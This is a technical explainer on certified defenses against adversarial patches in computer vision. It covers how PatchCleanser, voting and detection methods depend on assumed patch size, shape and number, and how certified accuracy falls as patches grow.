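# Assumptions about patch size, shape and number in defenses against adversarial patches

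## What a patch attack is and what a defense promises

An adversarial patch is a region of an image, or a sticker or garment in the physical world, whose content is designed to make a computer-vision model make a mistake. These models are mostly image classifiers, which give a picture a single label such as "dog" or "stop sign", and object detectors, which list the objects in a picture, each with a label and a box marking its position. An attacker can try to make a detector mislabel an object or miss it entirely.

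Researchers already knew that tiny changes to every pixel of an image could fool image classifiers. But an attacker can't make such changes across a whole physical scene, and *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) calls whole-image changes an unrealistic model of physical attacks. In a patch attack, the attacker may change only the pixels in a confined region, but may set them to any value. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) credits the first demonstration to Brown and colleagues, whose physical patch made several ImageNet classifiers predict the wrong class with high confidence. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

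The examples that worry people come mostly from driving. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of defenses with proofs, describe stickers that make a model read a stop sign as "speed limit 45", stickers that hide the sign from a detector, and a dirty-looking patch on the road that interferes with lane detection. These are physical attacks, in which the attacker alters the object and the camera records the change. In a digital attack, which laboratory studies usually substitute for a physical one, the attacker overwrites pixels in the image file. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) distinguishes the two by the stage of the recognition process at which the attacker intervenes, and it counts interference with the camera as physical too. Some physical attacks are not patches in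 the narrow sense. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, list published attacks by form, including light beams and projectors. Of the eleven attacks the survey lists for ordinary person detection, eight take the form of clothing.

### Which pixels the attacker controls

Every defense rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. Papers on adversarial patches usually assume that the attacker has the model's parameters and a full description of the defense, and they restrict only what the attacker can change.

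Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, a defense that hides parts of the image in turn and compares the resulting labels, write those restrictions down as follows. Take a clean image x. A region r is a grid with the same width and height as the image, holding a 0 at each pixel the attacker may overwrite and a 1 everywhere else. The region set R contains every region the attacker may choose. An attacked image then has the form

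x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z, with r in R and z any image whatever,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original outside the region and the second fills the inside with content of the attacker's choosing. Write A(x) for the set of all images that the attacker can reach from x in this way.

The only condition on z is that its pixel values are legal, so all the assumptions about the patch are in R. A proof that holds for every z covers any pattern, whether noise or a floral print, and any change that printing or lighting makes to it.

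The patch budget describes R by limiting the size, shape and number of patches, and none of these limits can be derived from the other two. Suppose R contains every 32-by-32 square in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. A 40-by-40 square is too big to be in R. A strip four pixels high across the full width has 896 pixels, fewer than the 1,024 in a permitted square, but it is also outside R because no permitted square contains it. Two 16-by-16 squares in opposite corners are outside R too, although their combined area is half that of a permitted square. So a claim like "robust to patches of up to 2% of the image" is incomplete unless it also gives the shape and number of patches.

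The limits are maxima because z may agree with x at any pixel. An attacker who is allowed a square may leave part of it unchanged, so a proof against squares also covers any other shape that fits inside the square, as Chiang and colleagues point out. In a sparse attack, the attacker may change a fixed number of pixels anywhere in the image, without having to keep them together. This allows many more possible regions for the same number of pixels.

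### Tests and proofs

An empirical defense is one that its designers have tested by running some attacks and counting how often the model's output was still correct. Those attacks may have failed only because they were poorly designed, so a better attack might still succeed.

Certificates became attractive after Chiang and colleagues attacked two such defenses, Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, using knowledge of how each one preprocessed the image. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to around 10%, from roughly 70% with Local Gradient Smoothing and roughly 50% with Digital Watermarking.

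Local Gradient Smoothing dampens areas where neighboring pixel values change sharply, as they tend to in an adversarial patch. Digital Watermarking looks for dense areas where the classifier's error is unusually sensitive to the pixels, and masks them out. Against a standard attack that ignored the preprocessing and used a 42 by 42 pixel patch, the defended models kept 78% and 56% accuracy, respectively. To get past the smoothing, the attackers included it in the calculation that optimizes the patch. The masking step of Digital Watermarking has no usable derivative, so they treated it as if it did nothing when computing how to improve the patch. At the same patch size, accuracy dropped to 14% and 13%. Both defenses therefore failed within their own patch budget, even though the attackers placed patches only in the corners of the image.

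An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a more recent evaluation, finds that such attacks can still substantially bypass existing defenses, although defenses built on complex or randomized models resist them relatively well.

A certified defense comes with a proof that, on certain images, no attack within the patch budget can succeed. The proof covers everything in A(x), so it holds against adaptive attacks and any stronger attacks devised later. The accuracy that matters is accuracy under the worst permitted attack, which is generally intractable to compute. Chiang and colleagues note that testing gives an upper bound on it, since a better attack can only lower the measured accuracy, and certification gives a lower bound.

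Defenses also differ in what they prove. Certified recovery means that the defended model returns the correct label y for every image in A(x). Certified detection is weaker. For every image in A(x), the model either returns y or raises an alert, and after an alert it may decline to answer. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) offers certified detection. Its system blanks out each part of the picture in turn and refuses to classify when votes over the blanked copies firmly favor different labels. An attacker cannot get a wrong label accepted on a certified image, but can force the system to refuse every time. This is tolerable if a person is available to check the picture, but much less so, *PatchCleanser* argues, in a fully autonomous car.

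Results for the two promises should not be ranked together. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues tested their method and Minority Reports with the same masks against a square patch covering 2% of the image on ImageNet. Minority Reports could reach 74.3% certified accuracy, against about 60% for PatchCleanser, but it lost accuracy on clean images. When both had clean accuracy of around 84%, their certified accuracy was about the same. Clean accuracy figures also need care, because a detection defense can raise false alarms on clean images. Xiang and colleagues note in their survey that three papers reported higher clean accuracy because they did not count these alarms as errors.

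### What certified accuracy measures

Certified accuracy is the share of labeled test images that the defended model classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly under any attack within a stated patch budget. PatchCleanser's best-known figure is 62.1% on ImageNet, for one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, and its clean accuracy in the same setting is 83.9%. The model therefore classifies about 22% of the test images correctly without an attack but has no proof either way for what happens under one. Some of these images may still be safe, because a failed proof doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

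The figure is an average over a test set. The certification procedure checks the model's answers against the correct label, which a camera on a road does not supply. Xiang and colleagues state in *PatchCleanser* that they do not aim to guarantee anything about individual images in the wild. If the next photograph resembles the test images, there is roughly a 62% chance that it belongs to the protected group.

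A certified accuracy describes a defense together with a particular model, its training and a dataset, so it may not hold for images unlike the test images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser to a traffic-sign dataset with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The unmodified defense certifies 1.7% of the images with one network and 4.8% with another, because normally trained networks misread signs when a mask covers part of them. After training that accustoms the networks to masks, the same defense certifies 53.5% and 60.0%. The experiment used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once, so the decimals are unreliable, but they don't affect the conclusion that the gap is more than 50 points.

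A defense can sometimes certify its answer on an individual new image, which may or may not contain a permitted patch. The clean original differs from the received image only within one permitted region, so a single permitted patch could turn the received image back into the original. If the defended model gives the same answer on every image that such a patch could produce from the received one, that must also be its answer on the clean original. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which takes this argument from earlier work, shows that masking defenses of PatchCleanser's type cannot issue this certificate when it is most needed, because when a patch has changed the undefended model's label on a certified image, the patched image always fails the check. The paper's own system uses more masks and has a reported "adversarial certified accuracy" of 35.1% on ImageNet for a patch 16 pixels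 wide. The certificate establishes only that the answer agrees with the clean one, which could be wrong, and it assumes that every input is either clean or within the patch budget.

### Where the single small square came from

Most of the figures above are for one square patch covering 1% to 3% of the pixels. Two percent of a 224-by-224 image is about 1,000 pixels, or a square of roughly 32 by 32, which is one seventh as wide as the image. If a road sign 70 centimeters across exactly filled the frame, a patch of this size would be a sticker 10 centimeters wide.

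The choice does not seem to be based on any study of real attackers. Chiang and colleagues, in the first certified defense, assumed a square patch of prescribed size unless they noted otherwise. McCoyd and colleagues measured how large a patch an attacker needs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, a 4-by-4 patch succeeded against 19% of the images, a 6-by-6 patch against 45% and an 8-by-8 patch against 80%. They then used 5-by-5 patches on all their datasets because recent work (they cite Chiang and colleagues) had focused on that size. They justified the shape in one sentence, "For simplicity, we restrict the attacker to a square patch", and added that other shapes would work too if known in advance.

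A year later, Xiang and colleagues cited precedent in *PatchCleanser*, writing that assuming one square anywhere in the image "enables a performance comparison with prior works". Following those works, they tested squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image on ImageNet, and 0.4% and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. The 2.4% patch is the same 5-by-5 square, which covers 25 of 1,024 pixels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses it too, but as a square 35 pixels wide, the size a 5-pixel square becomes when a 32-pixel image is enlarged to 224.

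Using a standard patch size is reasonable because it makes defenses comparable. Everyone reports results for the 2% square on ImageNet, so we can see that PatchCleanser raised certified recovery there from 26.0%, the best earlier result, to 62.1%. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) claims 75.5% for its own method on the same test.

The need to limit computation probably helped keep the convention in place, though neither McCoyd and colleagues nor *PatchCleanser* gives this as the reason for choosing a square. A square n pixels wide fits into an image m pixels wide at (m − n + 1)² positions. A 5-pixel square has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 picture, and the method of Chiang and colleagues needs a separate calculation for each. A 32-pixel square on a 224-pixel image has 37,249, and two such squares have nearly 700 million pairs of positions. Later defenses avoid enumerating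 every position, but a larger set of possible patch regions still requires more computation or reduces accuracy.

Later defenses have kept the convention of a single small patch. Lyu and colleagues test the sizes commonly adopted in prior work, squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, and Zhou and colleagues assume one square patch by default. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) promotes its empirical defense as not needing to know the patch size, and tests it at the same three sizes. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues list the focus on one small patch among the field's limitations, since an attacker could put up several patches and any patch grows in the image as a car approaches it. By their count, only three papers had shown non-trivial certified robustness against two patches, and only five against patches covering more than 10% of the image.

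## How certified defenses use the assumed patch

Most certified recovery defenses either mask parts of the image or take votes. A masking defense covers different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one mask hides the patch. A voting defense, which Zhou and colleagues call "smoothing-based", classifies many small pieces of the image separately and relies on the patch reaching only a few of them. Both kinds reduce the patch budget to a size that the defender must supply, and the proof uses that size in only one line. The rest of the proof concerns how the classifier behaves on clean images.

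### Masks that hide every permitted patch

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, or whether there is one, so PatchCleanser uses a covering mask set. For any permitted patch, at least one mask in the set hides it completely. Like a region r, a mask is a grid of zeros and ones, with a 0 at each pixel it hides. Xiang and colleagues formally define a covering mask set as one that contains, for every region r in R, a mask with a 0 wherever r has a 0.

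The simplest covering set has a mask of the patch's own size at every possible position. For a 32-pixel square on a 224-pixel image that means 37,249 masks, far too many to run a classifier on each. Xiang and colleagues therefore place the masks s pixels apart and enlarge them to close the gaps. Take two neighboring masks of width m, one starting at column 0 and the next at column s. A patch of width p begins to stick out of the left-hand mask when it starts at column m − p + 1. The next mask has to start there or earlier, so s can be at most m − p + 1. With k masks along each side of the image, this gives

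s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where n is the width of the image and the brackets mean rounding up. The spacing s is called the stride. The p in these formulas is the defender's estimate of the patch width, for which Xiang and colleagues use a different symbol from the actual width. They call it a security parameter.

For n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the mask width is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last would start at 165, but it is moved back to fit inside the image. The same six positions apply vertically, which makes 36 square masks. Each hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch it is meant to remove.

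A defender who lacks the computing power for 36 masks can use fewer, larger ones. With k = 3 there are nine masks, each 96 pixels wide and hiding 18% of the picture. However, Xiang and colleagues point out that classifiers make more mistakes when the masks are larger.

### Two rounds of masking

Covering guarantees that at least one masked copy of an attacked image contains no trace of the patch, and the classifier probably labels that copy correctly. However, that copy is hard to identify. Suppose the classifier labels 35 masked copies "cat" and one "dog". The lone "dog" may be the only correct label if the image contains a patch, but in a clean image it may just mean that one mask hid the cat's face.

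PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to tell these situations apart. The whole procedure is short:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label (Case I).
2. Otherwise, note the majority label and go through the masks that gave a different one. Keep such a mask in place and add every mask in the set, in turn, on top of it. If all the resulting labels agree, return that label (Case II). If they don't, discard the mask and try the next.
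3. If every minority mask has failed this test, return the majority label (Case III).

If the labels in step 2 all agree, they must agree on the minority label. One of the added masks is the mask already in place, and applying it again doesn't change the image, so at least one of the labels is always the minority label.

The reasoning behind step 2 is that a mask that removes the patch leaves a clean picture, so further masks shouldn't change the label. If the patch is still visible, one of the added masks will hide it, the correct label will probably reappear, and the labels will no longer agree.

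An image needs only 36 runs of the classifier if its first-round labels all agree. In the worst case, the classifier runs on the image with each mask alone and with each pair of masks, which takes 36 + 630 = 666 runs.

To certify a test image, Xiang and colleagues check that the classifier gives the clean image the correct label y under all 666 of these combinations, a property they call two-mask correctness. The check doesn't involve a patch or an attack. It is slow but feasible. Zhou and colleagues quote 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser on ImageNet's validation images.

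A single wrong label among the 666 loses the certificate, which explains the near-total failure on traffic signs described earlier. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* breaks the errors down by mask position for a small, normally trained network. Masks at the border of the picture caused about 3% error, but the error rate was 50% to 59% for the four masks over the center, where the symbol is. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test earned a certificate, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. The covering condition held throughout, but the classifier could not reliably read a clean sign with a mask on it. When the researchers applied real patches, optimized against the undefended network, accuracy was 76.1% without the defense and 72.8% with it.

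### The line of the proof that uses the budget

Suppose a clean image x has two-mask correctness, and an attacker turns it into x′ by overwriting some region r in R. Because the mask set is covering, it contains a mask that hides all of r. Call this mask C. The images x and x′ differ only inside r, so once C is in place they are identical:

x′ ⊙ C = x ⊙ C.

This is the only line that uses the patch budget. Because of it, any prediction made with C in place is the same as on the clean image, and two-mask correctness guarantees that this prediction is y. It follows that each of the three ways the procedure can return a label returns y.

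In Case I, a wrong label would need the agreement of every mask, including C. But C gives y.

In Case II, the defense can return a wrong label only if some minority mask D gives that label and still gives it whichever mask is added. One of the added masks is C, which removes the patch and changes the label to y, so the predictions with D in place don't all agree on the wrong label.

Case III could return a wrong label only if the majority label was wrong. The mask C, which gives the correct label y, would then be in the minority, so step 2 would have tested it. Because C leaves only clean pixels visible, every added mask would also have given y, and the procedure would have returned y before reaching step 3.

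The procedure always returns some label, so it must return y. This holds for any region that fits behind one of the masks, even one the defender did not anticipate. A 64-pixel square that lines up exactly with one of the 36 masks in the example is also covered, although it has four times the permitted area, but the defender cannot make the attacker place it there.

### A patch one pixel too wide

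In the example, one mask covers columns 0 to 63, and the next covers columns 33 to 96. A 33-pixel patch that starts at column 32 ends at column 64. No mask covers the whole patch, because the first misses column 64 and the second misses column 32.

There are four such starting columns, 32, 65, 98 and 131, and four corresponding rows, so no mask fully covers a 33-pixel square at about 4% of its possible positions. The gaps are much wider for a 40-pixel square. Each of the six masks can cover it from 25 starting columns, for a total of 150 out of 185 possible columns. The same count applies to rows, so some mask fully covers the square at (150/185)², or about 66%, of positions, and none does at the remaining 34% or so. A patch of 65 pixels or more is wider than any mask, so no mask can fully cover it at any position.

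The 4% understates the loss of protection, because the attacker chooses the patch's position and needs only one that is uncovered. If R contains 33-pixel squares, this mask set doesn't cover R, so mask C may not exist and the argument above doesn't apply. The certification procedure of Xiang and colleagues first checks the covering condition and certifies no images if the condition fails. A defender who expects 40-pixel patches has to run the formulas again, which gives a stride of 31 and masks 70 pixels wide, and then repeat the 666 checks with the larger masks. The next section covers the resulting loss of accuracy.

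A patch that no mask fully covers may still fail to fool the defense. If a patch measuring 33 by 33 pixels is in the worst position, the mask that covers the most of it leaves an L-shaped strip of 65 of its 1,089 pixels exposed. Many classifiers would still give the right label with only that strip of the patch visible.

The procedure does help the attacker somewhat, though. Step 2 discards a minority mask with the correct label as soon as one of the 36 added masks changes the label. The sliver therefore only has to fool the classifier in combination with some second mask that hides an important part of the object. If the attacker can arrange this for every mask that gives the correct label, and the majority label is wrong, Case III returns the wrong label. Since the proof no longer applies, experiments would be needed to measure how often this works.

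### CertMask and the attempt to use one round

The second round takes a lot of computation, and CertMask is a recent attempt to avoid it. Lyu and colleagues arrange the masks so that any permitted patch is hidden by several of them, then count how many masked images get the same label.

A mask hides a patch exactly when the patch's center lies far enough inside the mask's edges, so hiding a patch of width p behind a mask of width M is equivalent to covering a point with an interval of length M − p. The masks can then be placed so that these shorter intervals touch end to end. On an image of width L, one row needs L/(M − p) masks, rounded up, and Lyu and colleagues prove that this is the minimum. To hide every patch several times, they interleave shifted copies of the grid. Their main experiments use sixfold coverage, three times horizontally and twice vertically.

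CertMask returns the common label if the predictions on all the masked images agree. If they disagree and some label appears exactly six times, it returns that label, because exactly six masks hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

The number of classifier runs in CertMask grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. This saves runs when both methods use the same masks, but Lyu and colleagues use smaller ones, only 48 pixels wide for the 2% patch. With p = 32, their formula requires 3 × 224/16 = 42 masks across and 2 × 224/16 = 28 down, or 1,176 in total. PatchCleanser needs at most 666 runs with its 36 larger masks. If CertMask also used 64-pixel masks, the formula would give 294. Smaller masks hide less of the object, which should help accuracy, but they raise the number of runs above PatchCleanser's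 maximum.

CertMask's reported certified accuracy of 75.5% needs more caution than the other figures here. The paper's four theorems are all about coverage, and none shows that the counting rule returns the right label when there is a patch. The rule as described has a gap. Six masks hide the patch and give the correct label, while the attacker can influence the labels from most of the remaining masks. If a few masks that hide nearly all of the patch also give the correct label, which could easily happen, that label appears more than six times. If no label then appears exactly six times, CertMask falls back on the majority, which may be the attacker's choice. PatchCleanser's second round exists to rule out this kind of outcome. Until there is a proof for the counting rule, 75.5% is best treated as the paper's own figure, not as an established lower bound.

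CertMask also needs the patch's dimensions in advance. Lyu and colleagues write, "We only assume a known patch size", and add in an appendix to the extended version that a patch of another shape remains covered if it fits inside the assumed rectangle. However, the counting rule can still fail for such a patch. About 24 of the masks designed for a 32-pixel patch would hide a 16-pixel patch, and a rule that looks for exactly six matching labels would miss them. The counting rule therefore needs the patch's actual size, whereas PatchCleanser needs only a maximum. Lyu and colleagues leave unknown patch sizes to future work.

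### Counting the votes a patch can reach

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense that classifies an image one vertical band at a time. The classifier receives a band of width b, with the rest of the image replaced by a special "no information" value, and votes for a label. The band then moves one column to the right and the process repeats. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image has 32 bands. The label with the most votes wins, and ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed list. The classifier may vote for more than one label on a band, or abstain if the band shows nothing useful.

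A patch that starts at column i and has width p overlaps the bands that start anywhere from column i − b + 1 to column i + p − 1. That makes

p + b − 1 bands.

The proof depends on the assumed patch size through the number of bands the patch can touch, which is at most p + b − 1. Every other band shows the same pixels as before, so its vote can't change. At worst, the attacker moves p + b − 1 votes from the leading label to one rival, which reduces the lead by 2(p + b − 1). The winner stays the same if the lead is greater than this reduction, or equal to it when the leading label would win a tie.

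Levine and Feizi got their best results on CIFAR-10 with bands of width 4. A 5-pixel patch then touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands, so the top class has to lead by more than 16 votes. A 7-pixel patch touches 10 bands, so the lead has to exceed 20 votes.

Suppose an image gets 25 votes for "dog" and 6 for "cat", with one band abstaining, so "dog" leads by 19. The table shows the worst effect that patches of different widths can have on this lead.

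| Patch width | Bands touched | "Dog" after the worst attack | "Cat" after the worst attack | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 8 | 17 | 14 | Yes |
| 6 pixels | 9 | 16 | 15 | Yes |
| 7 pixels | 10 | 15 | 16 | No |

So this image is certified against patches up to 6 pixels wide. An image with all 32 votes for one label would be certified up to 12 pixels, or 13 if that label wins ties. An image with 20 votes against 12 would be certified only against a patch one pixel wide, and only if the leading label wins ties.

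The vote totals therefore determine the largest patch size certified for each image. The defender doesn't need to choose p before running the defense, because p doesn't affect the votes or the label. In PatchCleanser, by contrast, the assumed size determines the masks, and each image is either certified for those masks or not. If the patch is a pixel wider than expected, a voting defense loses certificates only for images whose largest certified size was the expected size. Levine and Feizi found that the best band width on CIFAR-10 didn't seem to depend on the patch size, so one trained model can work for several sizes.

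To overturn the 25-to-6 vote with a 7-pixel patch, an attacker would still have to change the votes of all ten affected bands from "dog" to "cat", using only the part of the patch visible in each band.

The method depends heavily on the changed pixels being in one place. Levine and Feizi's earlier defense against sparse attacks shows the classifier a few pixels picked at random from all over the image. They compare this with showing it a single block of pixels. If the classifier sees four pixels of an 8-by-8 image, the chance that at least one belongs to a 3-by-3 patch is 46% when the pixels are scattered and 25% when they form a 2-by-2 block. A connected block is also easier to recognize than the same number of scattered pixels.

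There are also far fewer connected pieces, so the defender can try all of them and get an exact count. On CIFAR-10, this takes 32 runs of the classifier, while the random method takes between 10,000 and 100,000 and gives only a statistical estimate. When both methods used bands, counting them all instead of sampling them randomly raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can spread the changes out. Eight altered pixels placed four columns apart would touch all 32 bands, while a permitted 5-by-5 patch has 25 pixels and touches only eight. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defense against several patches, objects on these grounds that such guarantees rest on assumptions about size and placement that don't always hold. Its example is medical imaging, where artifacts may be irregular, overlapping or scattered. The objection about placement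 is right for changes in several places at once, but it doesn't apply to a single patch, because the vote count allows that patch to be anywhere in the image.

Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks in place of bands. A patch then touches (p + b − 1)² blocks, and the same argument holds with that number. Bands gave somewhat better certified accuracy. The count for vertical bands doesn't depend on the patch's height, which becomes important for patches of other shapes.

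### Small receptive fields

Soon afterwards, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) developed *PatchGuard*, which applies a similar limit inside the neural network. A typical convolutional image classifier computes many local features, each from one part of the picture, called its receptive field, and averages them to reach a decision. In ResNet-50, a standard network, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a typical input image, so even a small patch lies within the receptive fields of most features. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, a patch covering 3% of the pixels made the network misclassify 99.9% of the images.

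PatchGuard uses networks with small receptive fields, for instance 17 pixels wide. If the receptive fields start 8 pixels apart, a 32×32-pixel patch overlaps six of them in each direction, or 36 out of several hundred. The assumed patch size therefore limits how many features an attacker can corrupt, and the defender has to know an upper bound on the patch size.

Limiting the number of features a patch can corrupt isn't enough if the network averages its features, because a few very large values can outweigh the rest. PatchGuard therefore looks for a group of features with suspiciously strong evidence for a label and removes it before adding up the remainder. The attacker has to choose between strong features, which the defense removes, and weak ones, which are too few to change the result. The PatchGuard paper shows that Levine and Feizi's method, usually called De-randomized Smoothing,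 is a special case of its framework, because a classifier that processes one band of the image at a time is in effect a network whose receptive field is that band.

### Current certified accuracies

Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5-pixel square in 2020, but only 13.9% of ImageNet images against a 42-pixel one. PatchCleanser reached 62.1% on ImageNet in 2022. Both results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives ImageNet figures from the 2025 and 2026 papers for one 32-pixel square patch, which covers 2% of the image. Some figures are the papers' own measurements, and others are quoted from earlier work.

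| Defense | Type | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertMask | Masking, one round | 84.5% | 75.5% (see above) | Lyu and colleagues |
| MSGreedyCutout | Masking | 82.4% | 64.9% | Lyu and colleagues |
| PatchCURE | Masking | 81.4% | 53.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| MRCert | Masking, up to four masks at once | 81.3% | 39.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| ViP | Voting | 70.8% | 41.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
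| VOT | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Smoothed ViT | Voting | 69.3% | 38.3% | Zhou and colleagues |

MSGreedyCutout uses PatchCleanser's procedure with a classifier trained on partly hidden images, so the proof given above also applies to its 64.9%. That is the highest figure in the table apart from CertMask's, and it is less than three points above the result from 2022. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser by some of the same authors. MRCert scores lower because it is designed to prove a stronger guarantee. To certify even a clean image, it requires the correct label under every combination of three masks, while PatchCleanser requires it for every pair.

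The voting defenses are about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images than the masking defenses. A voting defense's classifier has to recognize an object from a small piece of the image, even without an attack. A masking defense always shows the classifier most of the image, and on a clean image it usually stops after the first round.

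## Patch size: setting a maximum and going over it

Those figures are all for a square 32 pixels wide, and the defender has to decide whether 32 pixels is enough. This is difficult because the attacker chooses the patch's physical size, but its size in pixels also depends on its distance from the camera.

### From centimeters to pixels

A flat object that faces the camera has a width in the image of

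w = f × W / Z,

where W is its real width, Z is its distance and f is the focal length in pixels. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a patch 20 centimeters wide. The patch is 10 pixels wide at 20 meters, 40 at 5 meters and 100 at 2 meters. Its area grows from 100 pixels to 10,000, so its share of the image grows a hundredfold as the camera approaches.

In an image 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, a limit of 2% allows a square patch 141 pixels wide. That is 2.8 meters across at a distance of 20 meters, but only 14 centimeters at 1 meter. A 20-centimeter patch exceeds the limit once the camera is closer than about 1.4 meters. So "2% of the image" fixes a maximum physical size only if the defender also states a minimum distance. To cover a sticker of a given size, the defender has to set the limit using the shortest distance at which the model's output still matters.

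Many systems first locate the object, crop the image to it and rescale the crop to the classifier's input size. Rescaling changes the patch and the object by the same factor, so the patch's share of the crop stays roughly constant at any distance. If the crop fits the object exactly, a 20-centimeter patch on a 70-centimeter sign takes up (20/70)², or 8.2%, of the crop. On a 224-pixel input, the patch is 64 pixels wide and has four times the area of the standard test patch. Patterned clothing, which a later section covers, can fill most of a person's crop. With cropping, a limit on the patch's share of the input therefore also limits its physical size relative to the object, but a defender may need a limit far above 2%.

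### Recovery at larger sizes

Xiang and colleagues ran PatchCleanser on ImageNet with patches of increasing size, using 36 masks throughout. Certified accuracy was 66.4% for a square patch covering 1% of the pixels and 59.0% for one covering 3%. The table compares the standard 2% patch with much larger ones. Its mask widths and hidden areas follow from the formulas in the previous section.

| Patch | Share of image | Mask width | Most that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
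|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 2% | 64 pixels | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64 by 64 | 8% | 90 pixels | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 by 112 | 25% | 130 pixels | 65% | 20.5% |

The values in the last column fall because the certificate requires the model to predict the correct label under every pair of masks. In the bottom row, one of those pairs leaves only two corners of the picture visible, each 94 pixels wide. Surprisingly, a fifth of the images still pass.

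A second group, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), got similar results when they ran PatchCleanser at other sizes on ImageNet in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*. Certified accuracy fell from 53.2% for a patch 50 pixels wide to 43.4% at 70 pixels, 31.7% at 90, 22.0% at 110, and 9.6% at 141, where the patch covers 40% of the image.

The certified accuracy of voting defenses falls to zero at much smaller patch sizes. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, Levine and Feizi's band method certified no ImageNet images against a 96-pixel patch. Yang and colleagues derive a limit from the vote count that partly explains this result. An image W pixels wide has only W bands, so if the patch touches more than W/2 of them, the method can't certify the image even when the vote is unanimous. A patch wider than half the image always touches more than W/2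 bands, however good the classifier is.

Recent papers on recovery mostly add results for small patches. The 48-pixel masks that Lyu and colleagues use in CertMask leave little room for larger patches. By their formula, widening the patch from 32 to 40 pixels quadruples the number of classifier runs, to 4,704. No number of 48-pixel masks is enough for a 48-pixel patch, so the defender has to use larger masks.

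Zhou and colleagues' headline figure for MRCert is for a patch covering only 0.5% of the image. The patch is probably this small because larger patches need larger masks, and MRCert's certificate for an image that already carries a patch involves combinations of four masks. If the defender uses 36 masks, as PatchCleanser does, four of them can hide 20% of the image for a 16-pixel patch and 33% for a 32-pixel one.

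### Detection at larger sizes

The fullest recent comparison across patch sizes is for certified detection. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* introduces a detection defense called HiCert and compares it with the rule that most earlier detection defenses share. That rule raises an alert if any masked copy of an image gets a different label from the unmasked image, and it certifies a test image if every masked copy gets the true label. One mask per copy is enough because, if a patch causes a wrong label, the mask that covers the patch restores the true label, and the disagreement triggers the alert.

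HiCert also uses the classifier's confidence in each label, a number between 0 and 1. It raises an alert in one further case, when a masked copy gets the same label as the whole image but with confidence below a threshold. It can therefore certify images that the classifier gets wrong under some masks, as long as the confidence in each wrong label is below the threshold.

To see why, suppose the patch lies behind one of the masks that cause an error. With that mask in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier gives it the same wrong label with the same low confidence. If the unmasked image gets a different label, the disagreement triggers the alert, and otherwise the low confidence triggers it.

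With a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet and a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies 82.0% of the images, nearly as many as the undefended model classifies correctly (82.5%). The older rule certifies 69.3%. HiCert also raises false alerts on 48.6% of the clean images the model classifies correctly, compared with 16.0% for the older rule. As a result, 42.4% of all test images get a correct label without an alert under HiCert, compared with 69.3% under the older rule. With a threshold of 1, HiCert would certify every image by raising an alert on all of them. The method suits a checkpoint where staff can inspect half the items by hand, but it would be hard to use in a car.

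The size comparison covers patches from 16 to 112 pixels and gives each certified accuracy as a fraction of its value at 16 pixels. On ImageNet, HiCert starts at 82.1% and keeps more than nine tenths of that, so it stays at about 74% or higher for the largest patches. The older rule falls from 71.7% to about 47%. With a different network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, HiCert falls more steeply, from 87.4% to about 55%, and the older rule falls from 81.7% to about 41%. HiCert can certify an image by raising an alert on it, so a certified accuracy of 74% doesn't mean that the system would be usable with patches that large.

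Detection degrades less than recovery as the patch grows, because its certificate needs only one mask at a time. For a 112-pixel patch, one 130-pixel mask hides 34% of the image, while two can hide 65%. The older rule's 47% is not a better result than PatchCleanser's 20.5%, because it is for detection, which is an easier guarantee, and comes from a different underlying network.

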